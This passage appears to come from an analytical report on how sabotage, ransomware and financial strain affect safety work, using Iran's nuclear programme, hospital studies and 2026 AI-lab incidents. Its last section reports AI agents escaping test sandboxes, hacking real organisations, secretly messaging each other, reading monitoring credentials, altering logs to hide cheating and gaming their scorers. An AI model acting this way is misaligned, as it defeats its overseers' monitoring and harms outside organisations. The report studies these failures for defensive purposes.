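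The evidence on the April 2021 explosion is better. David Albright, the physicist who also commented on fast16, told The Jerusalem Post that it might have damaged or destroyed as many as 15 cascades of about 170 centrifuges each, or around 2,500 machines. That would be half of the older centrifuges at the plant, but Iran had another 13,000 or so in storage. On 25 August, four and a half months after the explosion, the IAEA found uranium flowing through 29 of the plant's 30 cascades of older centrifuges. Albright had warned that cascades might run with damaged machines in them, so the count probably overstates the recovery.

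Six days after the explosion, Iran took its most provocative step and began enriching uranium to 60%. Power reactors typically need less than 5%, and weapons about 90%. Iran presented the new level as proof that the attack had not hurt it, but it had produced only about 2.4 kg by late May and 10 kg by the end of August. Albright estimated that one nuclear explosive would require 40 to 50 kg. At that summer's pace, Iran would have needed about 13 more months to reach 40 kg.

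Sabotage seems to have slowed Iran's bulk production of enriched uranium for some months and probably hastened its move to more dangerous material, enriched to 60%. Between May and August 2021, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium fell by about a quarter, mostly because it was using up barely enriched uranium to make more concentrated material. Its stock of 60% uranium quadrupled over the same months, though it remained small. The 60% uranium came from just over 300 centrifuges in a separate pilot plant, which were fed uranium that other machines had already enriched to 5%.

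This precedent is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a rival's AI project safer by slowing it down. A developer that lost much of its computing power could likewise concentrate the rest on its most alarming capability to show that the attack had failed.

### The US withdrawal as a rival explanation

Much of Iran's conduct can be explained without sabotage. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran began speeding up its programme the following year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, and passed the deal's enrichment limit of 3.67% in July 2019, a year before the Natanz explosion. In November 2021, an Iranian diplomat told the IAEA's board that the withdrawal and sanctions were the "root causes" of the situation, according to IRNA's *Iran calls on JCPOA participants to show good faith by removing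 sanctions* (2021). Iran had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but the dates support its claim on enrichment.

The US withdrawal from the nuclear deal explains the end of the extra inspections less well than it explains the end of the operational limits. When Iran dropped all operational limits on its nuclear work in January 2020, it promised to keep cooperating with the IAEA as before. The extra inspections continued for nearly three years after the US withdrawal and ended three months after Fakhrizadeh's death.

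The killing may still have changed only the timing. Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program* reports that parliament reclassified the bill as "double-urgency" after the assassination so that debate could start almost immediately, which means the bill already existed. The Arms Control Association thinks the killing "likely accelerated" it. Joe Biden had also just won the US presidency after promising to return to the deal, and a deadline on sanctions was a way to press his administration. Iran International's *Iran Parliament Passes Bill To Escalate Nuclear Standoff* reports that President Hassan Rouhani opposed the bill and had warned after the killing against taking "the bait". The assassination seems likely to have weakened Rouhani's position in a dispute that sanctions had started.

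Karaj is better evidence that sabotage harmed monitoring, because it can be compared with Iran's other sites. All were under the same sanctions and law, but in September 2021 inspectors could service their equipment everywhere except the Karaj workshop, which had been attacked in June. Natanz weakens this evidence a little, because it had been attacked in April and inspectors kept most of their access there. Iran also cut monitoring without any new attack when it removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, after the agency's board had criticised it over uranium traces at undeclared sites.

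The IAEA lost regular access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. By 2025 it could still visit the enrichment plants regularly and count the centrifuges installed there, but it could not determine how many Iran owned in total or how many it might have put elsewhere. Outside evaluators could end up in a similar position if a nervous AI developer let them test its finished models but told them nothing about what it was training.

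### Access since the open strikes

In June 2025, Israel and the United States stopped relying on covert methods and bombed Iran, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Twelve days after the first strikes, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers. Grajewski (2025) argued in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran* that the collapse of monitoring might matter more in the long run than the damage to the plants. The war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

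Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported in November that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The IAEA has been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% since the first strikes, although its guidelines call for a check every month. The day before the bombing began, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day but had to cancel. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

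Physical damage again explains little of this. Four Western governments cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the US president is threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran also raised concerns about the confidentiality of the IAEA's work after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. That worry is more plausible than the theory about the cameras, because a reward gives anyone who knows the sites a reason to talk.

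Open attack has therefore harmed monitoring far more than five years of suspected sabotage did. Iran also lost its enrichment plants, so monitoring did not necessarily suffer more than the programme. But most of the uranium that took years to enrich may have survived, and the stockpile is small enough to move by truck. Similarly, an AI company whose data centres were attacked could still have copies of its best model elsewhere, but nobody outside the company would be able to test them.

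## What organisations under attack or financial strain give up first

Iran is a single victim, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the sabotage. Hospitals provide better evidence, because criminals have attacked dozens of them and researchers can compare the victims with similar hospitals that escaped. The attackers usually use ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Ransomware gangs want money, so their choice of target reveals little about a rival AI project's aims. But the attacks show which functions fail, and which managers protect, when an organisation that can endanger people suddenly loses its computers.

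The number of patients a hospital treats is like an AI project's capability work, and the checks that protect those patients from harm are like the project's safety work. The analogy is loose because treating patients is also meant to keep them safe.

### Hospitals hit by ransomware

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using payment records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They followed each hospital from five weeks before the attack to about five weeks after, and compared it with similar hospitals in the same state that were far enough away that its patients were unlikely to end up there. Their tables list 148 attacked hospitals and 873 matched ones. Patient volume at the attacked hospitals fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

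The effect on deaths was harder to measure because very sick patients stay longer, so the people in a hospital on the day of an attack are sicker on average than those who went home the week before. The same gap exists at hospitals that weren't attacked, so Neprash and colleagues measured it there and subtracted it. That left 1.27 extra deaths per 100 patients at the attacked hospitals, a 34% rise over the average of 3.74. The rise was 38% when they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison.

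The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 11% to 57%. Leaving out two attacks on large hospital chains hardly changes the estimate, but the interval then barely includes zero. An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after discharge.

Care more likely got worse because clinicians had less information than because they had less time. There were fewer patients, and the draft found no change in the number of clinicians at work, so each should have had more time per patient. But in several attacks, doctors couldn't open patients' records or see their scans. Outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44% in the first week, roughly twice as much as patient volume. Imaging is about the closest thing a hospital has to evaluation, and it suffered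 because it depends heavily on computers, without anyone having to decide to sacrifice it.

The hospitals could also turn away new patients but couldn't easily move the ones already in their beds. An AI company would have a similar problem with models it had already released. It could postpone a training run after an attack, but customers would still be using its existing models, and someone would still have to monitor them.

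Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with first-hand accounts from Reddit. Attacks had disabled patient monitors, fetal monitors and ward alarms. In some cases they also disrupted the software that staff use to report harm to patients, so official counts of that harm are probably too low. The review lists harms but doesn't compare how often different systems failed, so it can't show that monitoring equipment was affected more than other systems.

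### Which patients hospitals turned away

In the American attacks, emergency and other unplanned admissions fell, but planned admissions did not. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26%. This is surprising if you expect organisations under attack to protect their most urgent work.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected 34 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in the National Health Service. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared them with trusts that escaped infection. The infected trusts lost 9% of their planned admissions but only 4% of their emergency ones, and they cancelled about 50% more outpatient appointments than the uninfected trusts.

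Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in emergency-department deaths, but these are rare, at about 0.3 per trust per day. Their confidence interval includes an increase of 0.1 deaths a day, so the study does not rule out a rise of about a third, as large as the rise in the American data.

The countries may differ partly because American hospitals could send emergency patients to other hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced patients. Rural hospitals have fewer neighbours, and *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that their emergency visits fell by 10%, compared with 19% at urban hospitals. The samples are small, so that gap could be due to chance.

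Neighbouring hospitals have limited room, though. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023) examines two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack that severely disrupted four hospitals nearby.

| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
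| Median wait | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Visits rose by 15%, but the number of patients who left before anyone examined them more than doubled. The study had no comparison group, and visits stayed well above their old level in the month after the attack, so the attack probably didn't cause all of the increase. In the much larger national sample, Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

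If an AI company's test systems were down, outside evaluators could test its model instead. They would need spare staff and computing power at short notice, and the company would have to be willing to hand over its model just after a break-in.

### Security repairs that slow urgent care

Hospitals also provide the nearest measured case of a lockdown harming a safety function. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied 3,025 US hospitals between 2012 and 2016, some of which had reported a data breach (the loss, theft or exposure of patient records). In the three years after a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, the test that can reveal a heart attack. The death rate within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points.

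Medical guidelines allow at most ten minutes for the test, so a 2.7-minute delay is serious. HIPAA Journal reports that, according to the researchers, heart-attack deaths had been falling by about 0.4 points a year, so a breach cancelled most of a year's progress.

Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) explains why the researchers blamed security fixes, rather than the data breaches themselves, for delays in heart tests. A stolen file shouldn't slow a test, and the delays kept growing for about three years, which fits the gradual introduction of new security rules better than it fits the breach. Longer passwords and faster automatic logouts are plausible causes, but the study had no record of which hospitals adopted which measures.

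If that explanation is right, nobody chose to weaken urgent care. The same logout rule might apply to a billing clerk and an emergency doctor, but only the doctor's work is urgent. In an AI company, strict access rules would similarly do the most harm to people who need access rarely but urgently, such as an analyst investigating an alarm about an AI agent. Johnson suggested a "break glass" option that lets staff bypass the controls in an emergency. An AI company could give its monitoring staff the same option and review each use afterwards, although an insider could abuse it.

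Chen, Chou and Peng (2025) found the opposite in *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality*, which examined almost 1.3 million admissions in Florida. After a breach, emergency patients reached a ward about half an hour sooner, and the share of heart attack patients who died in hospital fell by one percentage point. The breached hospitals had improved their information technology, which might explain both changes. An attack can prompt a victim to replace old systems that were slow as well as insecure.

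The Florida study is weaker than its huge number of patients makes it look, because they came from only 12 hospitals and each breach affects a whole hospital. A new manager or a rebuilt emergency department at two or three of those hospitals could have produced the result. Choi and colleagues' study deserves more weight because it covers far more hospitals, but the disagreement between the two studies is a good reason not to treat harm from lockdowns as established.

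Data breaches don't seem to have reduced hospitals' productivity. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, compared breached and unbreached hospitals in California. They measured productivity as value added (revenue minus the cost of supplies), adjusted for staff and equipment. Productivity was 0.5% lower in the year after a breach, with a confidence interval from about −4% to +3%, and slightly higher in the two years after that.

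Together with Choi and colleagues' result, this suggests that breached hospitals lost some safety and little or no output, as one would expect if lockdowns hit safety work first. However, the two studies cover different hospitals, and the productivity figures are based on only 31 breaches. Only 12% of the Californian breach records involved hacking or a computer failure. About two-thirds involved theft, often of data on desktop computers or laptops, and a stolen laptop is a much smaller shock to a hospital than a saboteur in its training cluster would be to an AI project.

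Choi and Johnson (2019), in *Understanding the relationship between data breaches and hospital advertising expenditures*, found that 72 breached hospitals increased their annual advertising spending by 64% relative to 915 other hospitals, though the interval runs from 7% to 252%. Victims may spend some of their money after an attack on trying to look trustworthy.

### Safety when money is short

An attack also costs money. McGlave and colleagues estimate that ransomware costs the average hospital between 0.5% and 1% of its annual revenue, and many hospitals have profit margins of only a few percent. Studies of companies that ran short of money for other reasons can therefore suggest what a damaged AI project might cut.

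Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with companies' accounts. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, the injury rate at its workplaces the following year was higher by about 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 6.5%.

Debt might not be the cause of the injuries, since bad managers could both borrow too much and run dangerous factories. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the start of the 2007–08 financial crisis, and swings in the oil price. These affected largely different companies. From the three together, Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries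 by about 8–12%.

They say safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and because serious accidents are so rare that a manager can't easily show what the spending achieved. Both reasons apply to AI safety work, perhaps more strongly. Companies also seldom record safety spending separately, so outsiders may not notice a cut until people get hurt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries also rise after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain the power to demand savings.

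None of this shows that companies cut safety first. A company short of cash usually cuts research, equipment and jobs too. An injury rate doesn't show whether safety lost a larger share of its budget than those areas did, so relative loss in these companies could be above or below 1.

Frontier AI developers also differ from the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's data because they have access to enormous sums of money. After an attack, they would probably be shorter of time than money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates the two pressures in US metal mines. When metal prices rose, mines had more money but also more to gain from every extra hour of digging, and injuries and violations of safety rules increased. When mines received extra cash without that added incentive to produce, injuries fell. A sabotaged AI developer in a close race would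 be like a mine during a price boom. Its investors could replace the lost money, but it would still be tempted to skip tests to make up for lost weeks.

Evidence from airlines suggests that more profitable companies resist such pressure better. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it tended to have 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes bad management a less likely explanation.

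The link was strongest at the smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest, possibly because government inspectors watched them more closely and left them less freedom to economise. If that is right, outside inspection protects safety when profits fall, and an AI developer that shut out its evaluators after an attack would remove that protection when it is most needed.

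However, Peter Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below target, and had the most accidents when profits were close to it, according to Brigham Young University. Managers who have nearly met a target can still reach it by making a small cut, but a small cut doesn't help those who are far below it. This fits the race model, in which caution is lowest when competitors are nearly level and a moderate setback can harm safety more than a severe one.

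### Threat and rigidity

The best-known theory of how organisations react to danger comes from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to a threat in similar ways, taking in less information and relying more on what they already believe. Control moves towards the top, and people fall back on the responses they know best. The paper drew together earlier experiments and case studies and did not test the whole theory on new data.

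Staw and his coauthors thought rigidity would help when a threat was familiar, because the well-practised response was probably right, and do harm when the threat was new. A security team that finds ordinary malware should follow its usual procedure. But if a model started behaving strangely and nobody knew whether a rival, a bug or the model itself was responsible, a small group of executives relying on old assumptions would be more likely to get it wrong, and less likely to hear from a junior evaluator with an awkward result.

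The theory predicts that an organisation will fall back on what it does best. For most AI developers that is training models, but a company whose staff had run the same safety tests before every release might hold on to those tests just as firmly. The theory therefore doesn't predict that safety work suffers most.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests the opposite. It holds that people who expect a loss become more willing to gamble to avoid it, so a company that had fallen behind might take a chance on an undertested model. Madsen's finding that airlines far below target have fewer accidents fits rigidity better than gambling, at least in a business where a crash can ruin the company.

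Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) helps reconcile the two. Gilbert studied American newspapers as the internet began to threaten their business. The threat persuaded managers to spend heavily on websites, but it also made them more attached to their old routines, so many of the sites did little more than copy the printed paper. By analogy, a sabotaged AI developer could double its evaluation budget and spend it all on more runs of tests that the saboteur had already learned to defeat, in which case the rising budget would hide the loss of effective testing.

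### Ranking functions by how long they can be down

Organisations can decide before an attack what to restore first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) sets out a method. Planners list the organisation's activities and estimate how long each could stop before the harm became unacceptable, which the guide calls the maximum tolerable downtime. They then identify the systems each activity needs and restore them in order of urgency. A system usually has to be back before the maximum tolerable downtime runs out, because staff need time to catch up on missed work.

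Suppose an attack disables an AI company's computers 24 days before a planned release, and the release tests take 21 days. If the company won't release a model without the tests, evaluation can be down for only three days without delaying the release. If the tests are optional, managers may decide the company can do without them for 90 days.

| Function | Tolerable downtime if safeguards are compulsory | Tolerable downtime if they are optional |
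|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Misuse classifiers | 4 hours | 14 days |
| Release tests | 3 days | 90 days |
| Main training run | 5 days | 5 days |
| Alignment research | 60 days | 60 days |

Engineers repair the release tests before the training run if safeguards are compulsory, and last if they are optional. The same applies to the classifiers that catch misuse, because a company that refuses to serve customers without them has to restore the classifiers and the service together. Managers in the two cases may care equally about safety and still make opposite decisions.

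The tests' protection depends on how close the release is and how long the tests take. If the release were 60 days away, the tests could be down for 39 days even under the strict rule, and the training run would rank above them. The managers could also move the tests down the list by cutting them from 21 days to 14, which would raise their tolerable downtime from three days to ten. Alignment research stays near the bottom in both columns because no release depends on it.

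The method also has a gap for covert sabotage, because it ranks functions by the harm caused when they stop, and a test that someone has tampered with keeps running. The guide does ask planners to set a recovery point, which is how much recent data they can tolerate losing. Unlogged actions by AI agents can't be recovered later, just like the missing camera footage at Karaj. Logging therefore needs to resume almost immediately, even if analysis of the logs can wait.

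### Companies that stopped product work

Some companies have put repairs ahead of new products after an attack. In December 2020 SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, learned that hackers had hidden a backdoor in its updates. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. Up to 18,000 customers, including government departments, had installed the updates. Tim Brown, the company's head of security, has said its engineers then put new features aside for about six months to work on security. SolarWinds also began building each release in separate environments and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to corrupt every environment in the same way.

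Okta, whose software manages employee logins for companies, paused product projects for 90 days after hackers stole customer data from its support system in 2023. In 2002, after computer worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features, and thousands of Windows developers stopped their normal work for about two months to look for flaws.

Microsoft's more recent experience shows that an attack may not be enough to make a company put security ahead of new products. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service, and in November the company announced a security programme. The following April a US government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and suggested that it hold back new cloud features until security had improved. In May Microsoft's chief executive, Satya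 Nadella, told employees to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its top executives' pay to security. Later that month Microsoft still announced Recall, a feature that frequently saved images of a user's screen, and postponed it only after security researchers objected.

In all these cases the attackers had reached customers through the company's own products, and the public knew. Customers could leave, and some of the most important were governments. Repairing security was therefore a way to save the business, much like restoring release tests when a release depends on them. These companies also wanted people to know they had paused. A company that fixed the flaw and carried on would have had no reason to announce it, so nobody knows how common such pauses are.

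Covert sabotage of a training run would create much less of this pressure. It would harm only the victim, which might never tell anyone, and the victim's customers would keep using the old model. Sabotage of the classifiers that stop misuse would be more like the SolarWinds attack, because people outside the company could get hurt and find out why.

A security pause wouldn't necessarily help safety work either, because the engineers hunting for an intruder might be the ones who normally keep the evaluation systems running. A pause also sets a company back further when its competitors are moving quickly. SolarWinds could delay new features for six months and still have a product that customers needed, but an AI developer that stopped for six months might come back a full generation of models behind.

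## Attacks and breaches at AI developers

By early December 2026, no AI developer or government had publicly confirmed that a rival had sabotaged its AI work. The public record contains one alleged saboteur inside a company, a dispute over whether an AI model spoils its customers' research, an accusation of spying, and a series of accidents in which models being tested broke into other organisations' computers. The accidents are the most informative about safety work because most happened in the systems developers use for evaluation.

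### The ByteDance intern

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused Tian Keyu, a doctoral student and intern, of altering code to disrupt a model's training. According to TechNode (2024), the company said Tian did this in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August and informed Tian's university. Tian repeatedly denied involvement.

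ByteDance described damage only to capability work, but accounts differ on how important that work was. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reported that ByteDance said its large models and commercial projects were unaffected. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the later lawsuit alleged a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training large language models.

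Up to three months may have passed between the first tampering and the dismissal. According to unconfirmed posts on Chinese social media, the intern attended meetings about the damage and pretended to know nothing. If so, colleagues knew training was going wrong before they knew why, which fits the earlier argument that people blame disappointing runs on ordinary causes.

The posts also claimed up to $10 million in damage, involving 8,000 chips. ByteDance called such claims "seriously exaggerated", though Futurism found commenters who thought the company was downplaying the damage. The company then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which legal experts thought consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing. If a chip costs $2 an hour, $1.1 million would pay for 8,000 chips for just under three days, and $10 million for 26 days. The lawsuit is probably the better guide to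 direct costs, because ByteDance had reason to minimise the damage in public but to claim all it could prove in court.

Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a Beijing court had accepted the case in November 2024. No judgment seems to have become public. Meanwhile, a paper Tian had written with ByteDance researchers won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to SHINE's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle*. If the accusation is true, the saboteur was an outstanding researcher with good reason to be working near the training code.

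The alleged motive is closer to that of Lazear's workers competing for a promotion than to that of companies in a race. Safety teams compete for the same chips, so a similar grievance could lead someone to sabotage them, although no such case is public.

### Accusations of spying and sabotage in 2026

*OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired an employee accused of planting a listening device in its executive conference room. The accusation is of spying, not sabotage, and doesn't concern safety work.

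The following month, several developers accused Anthropic of sabotage, claiming that its Claude models were deliberately spoiling their AI research. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) traces the dispute to a post by the developer Pietro Schirano that drew nearly 3 million views. Another developer compared an image model built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps with one built with Google's Gemini and trained for only 4,000, and blamed Claude for the difference. Anthropic replied that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work".

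This is poor evidence of sabotage. Models often write slow or faulty code unintentionally, and the developer who made the comparison used Gemini, a competing product, to look for faults in Claude's work. Giving each model the same task ten times, with graders who didn't know which model had done the work, would be much more informative.

Anthropic admitted that for two days in June it had secretly limited the help its Claude Fable 5 model gave customers with some AI research, and called this a mistake. This is the closest thing on record to one developer covertly holding back other people's AI research. It was not sabotage in the usual sense, because Anthropic restricted its own product and didn't break into anyone's systems. But a hidden limit could slow an outside safety researcher as easily as a competitor's engineer, and the safety researcher is less likely to have another strong model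 in-house.

### Intrusions at suppliers

AI developers depend on other companies for data, software and testing, and an intruder at one supplier may be able to reach several developers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is one such supplier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, without any human telling them to. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, when it did not yet know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

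OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that during the intrusion, some of the models also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Publishing a test can ruin it, because a later model may train on the material and then score well from memory. A saboteur could do this on purpose, and the victim's safety scores would improve.

Shared software was another weak point. The models got out of OpenAI's test environment through flaws in Artifactory, a product that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI reported at least one of these flaws to the maker, which had not known about it (OpenAI, 2026). In a separate test, one of Anthropic's models uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company.

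Attacks through shared software would probably harm both capability and safety work, while attacks on suppliers of test data or testing services would harm safety work directly.

### How well developers guard their tests

The tests in these incidents measured how well a model could break into computers. Developers give the model a target, often a piece of secret text on another machine, and remove the safeguards that would normally block such an attack. The test is supposed to run in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from real systems.

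The incident at OpenAI began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on Artifactory. Agents later used the service as a message board and found ways onto the internet. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), outside investigators counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to trick the software that scored their test.

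One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. Security staff rebuilt it and let testing resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, ten weeks after the first note.

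OpenAI already had monitoring software that could have caught the problem. The software checked models' written reasoning on many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that, according to an employee, models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. Developers have a good reason to turn off software that blocks a model's attacks during such a test, because blocking them would hide what the model can do, but that reason doesn't apply to software that only monitors.

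Anthropic had a similar gap. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most evaluations, the company ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts only after the tests had finished.

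Anthropic looked harder after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the model being tested had broken into a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected. The earliest break-in dated from April, three to four months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents, and a much larger search, in which Claude read 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

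Two leading developers therefore monitored evaluation less closely than other important work. This is better evidence for the exposure route than cases from hospitals or refineries, because it comes from AI projects. But it concerns models getting out of sandboxes, and a sandbox that a model can escape isn't necessarily easy for a human attacker to enter. Cyber tests are also unusual because they reward a model for finding security holes, so a team asking a model written questions about biology would not face the same problem.

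Training had serious faults too. OpenAI's agents first found each other during training, on systems that training and evaluation shared. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring, it found problems in over 10% of the tasks. In February, it had caught a model learning to cheat and discarded three days of training. It caught the cheating far faster than the break-ins, which took months to find, but it had noticed a similar habit in an older model only late in training. These cases are too different to show that faults last longer in evaluation.

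A saboteur who got into a test system might also reach the monitoring tools. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. They also tried to alter the logs of their actions to make their cheating look like honest work.

### One testing firm, four developers

Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests built by Irregular, a security-testing firm that also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular had mistakenly left its test machines connected to the internet. In one test, it had also mistakenly given an invented target company a name that matched a real website, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Models from all four developers broke into real organisations during Irregular's tests. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*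 (2026) reports that Google's model hacked three companies in May. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened separately, in OpenAI's own tests.

ComplexDiscovery also distinguishes these cases from tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access. Agents in those tests took 19 actions that the institute had not authorised, but no agent escaped a sandbox.

If AI developers share a testing firm, they are much more likely to all be without a reliable test at the same time. Suppose each testing firm has a 5% chance of a serious compromise in a year. If four developers use four independent firms, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19%, and the chance that all four are affected is about one in 160,000. If they share a firm, both chances are 5%. The expected number of affected developers is the same in both cases. Sharing also removes a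 check, because a developer whose results looked odd could not compare them with results from an unaffected firm.

Sharing a tester helped the developers discover the problem, though. Anthropic found the internet connection on 23 July and told Irregular four days later. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed all four developers in late July. If each had used a different tester, Google might have had to investigate for itself to find out what its model had done in May.

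A company that shares a testing firm with its rival has some reason not to sabotage the firm, since doing so might spoil its own results or delay its release. That reason is weak if the attacker can corrupt only the rival's tests, as fast16's developers corrupted only certain calculations. It doesn't apply to a government whose own developers use a different firm. For such a government, a shared tester is an efficient target because one intrusion might mislead several competitors. The attacker probably couldn't damage the models themselves that way, because outside testers normally use a model through a remote connection and don't hold its weights.

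### What the developers did next

OpenAI slowed its capability work. It tightened controls on its systems "at the cost of research velocity", locked away the model that had led the attack, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

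ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some testing of Astra, its next model, in early August. The company announced a pause in training its most advanced models after finding that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in ways it had not anticipated. In late September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and had resumed them by 31 August, with stricter rules for outside testers and new software that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Over the same period it paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some had still not restarted. It did not report delaying any release. Although the cyber tests were better protected when they resumed, cyber evaluation may have lost a larger share of its work in the short run than training did, because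 all the cyber tests stopped but only some of the training tasks did.

Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reported that Meta attributed the incident to a mistake by its evaluation partner. Meta and Google seem to have published much less than OpenAI or Anthropic about any changes to their testing.

Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them. This makes accidents less likely, but Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. Tests without it may underestimate what a model can do. The firm's precaution could therefore degrade safety work in much the same way as a lockdown after sabotage. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests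 Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that other developers and security firms were also reconsidering their methods.

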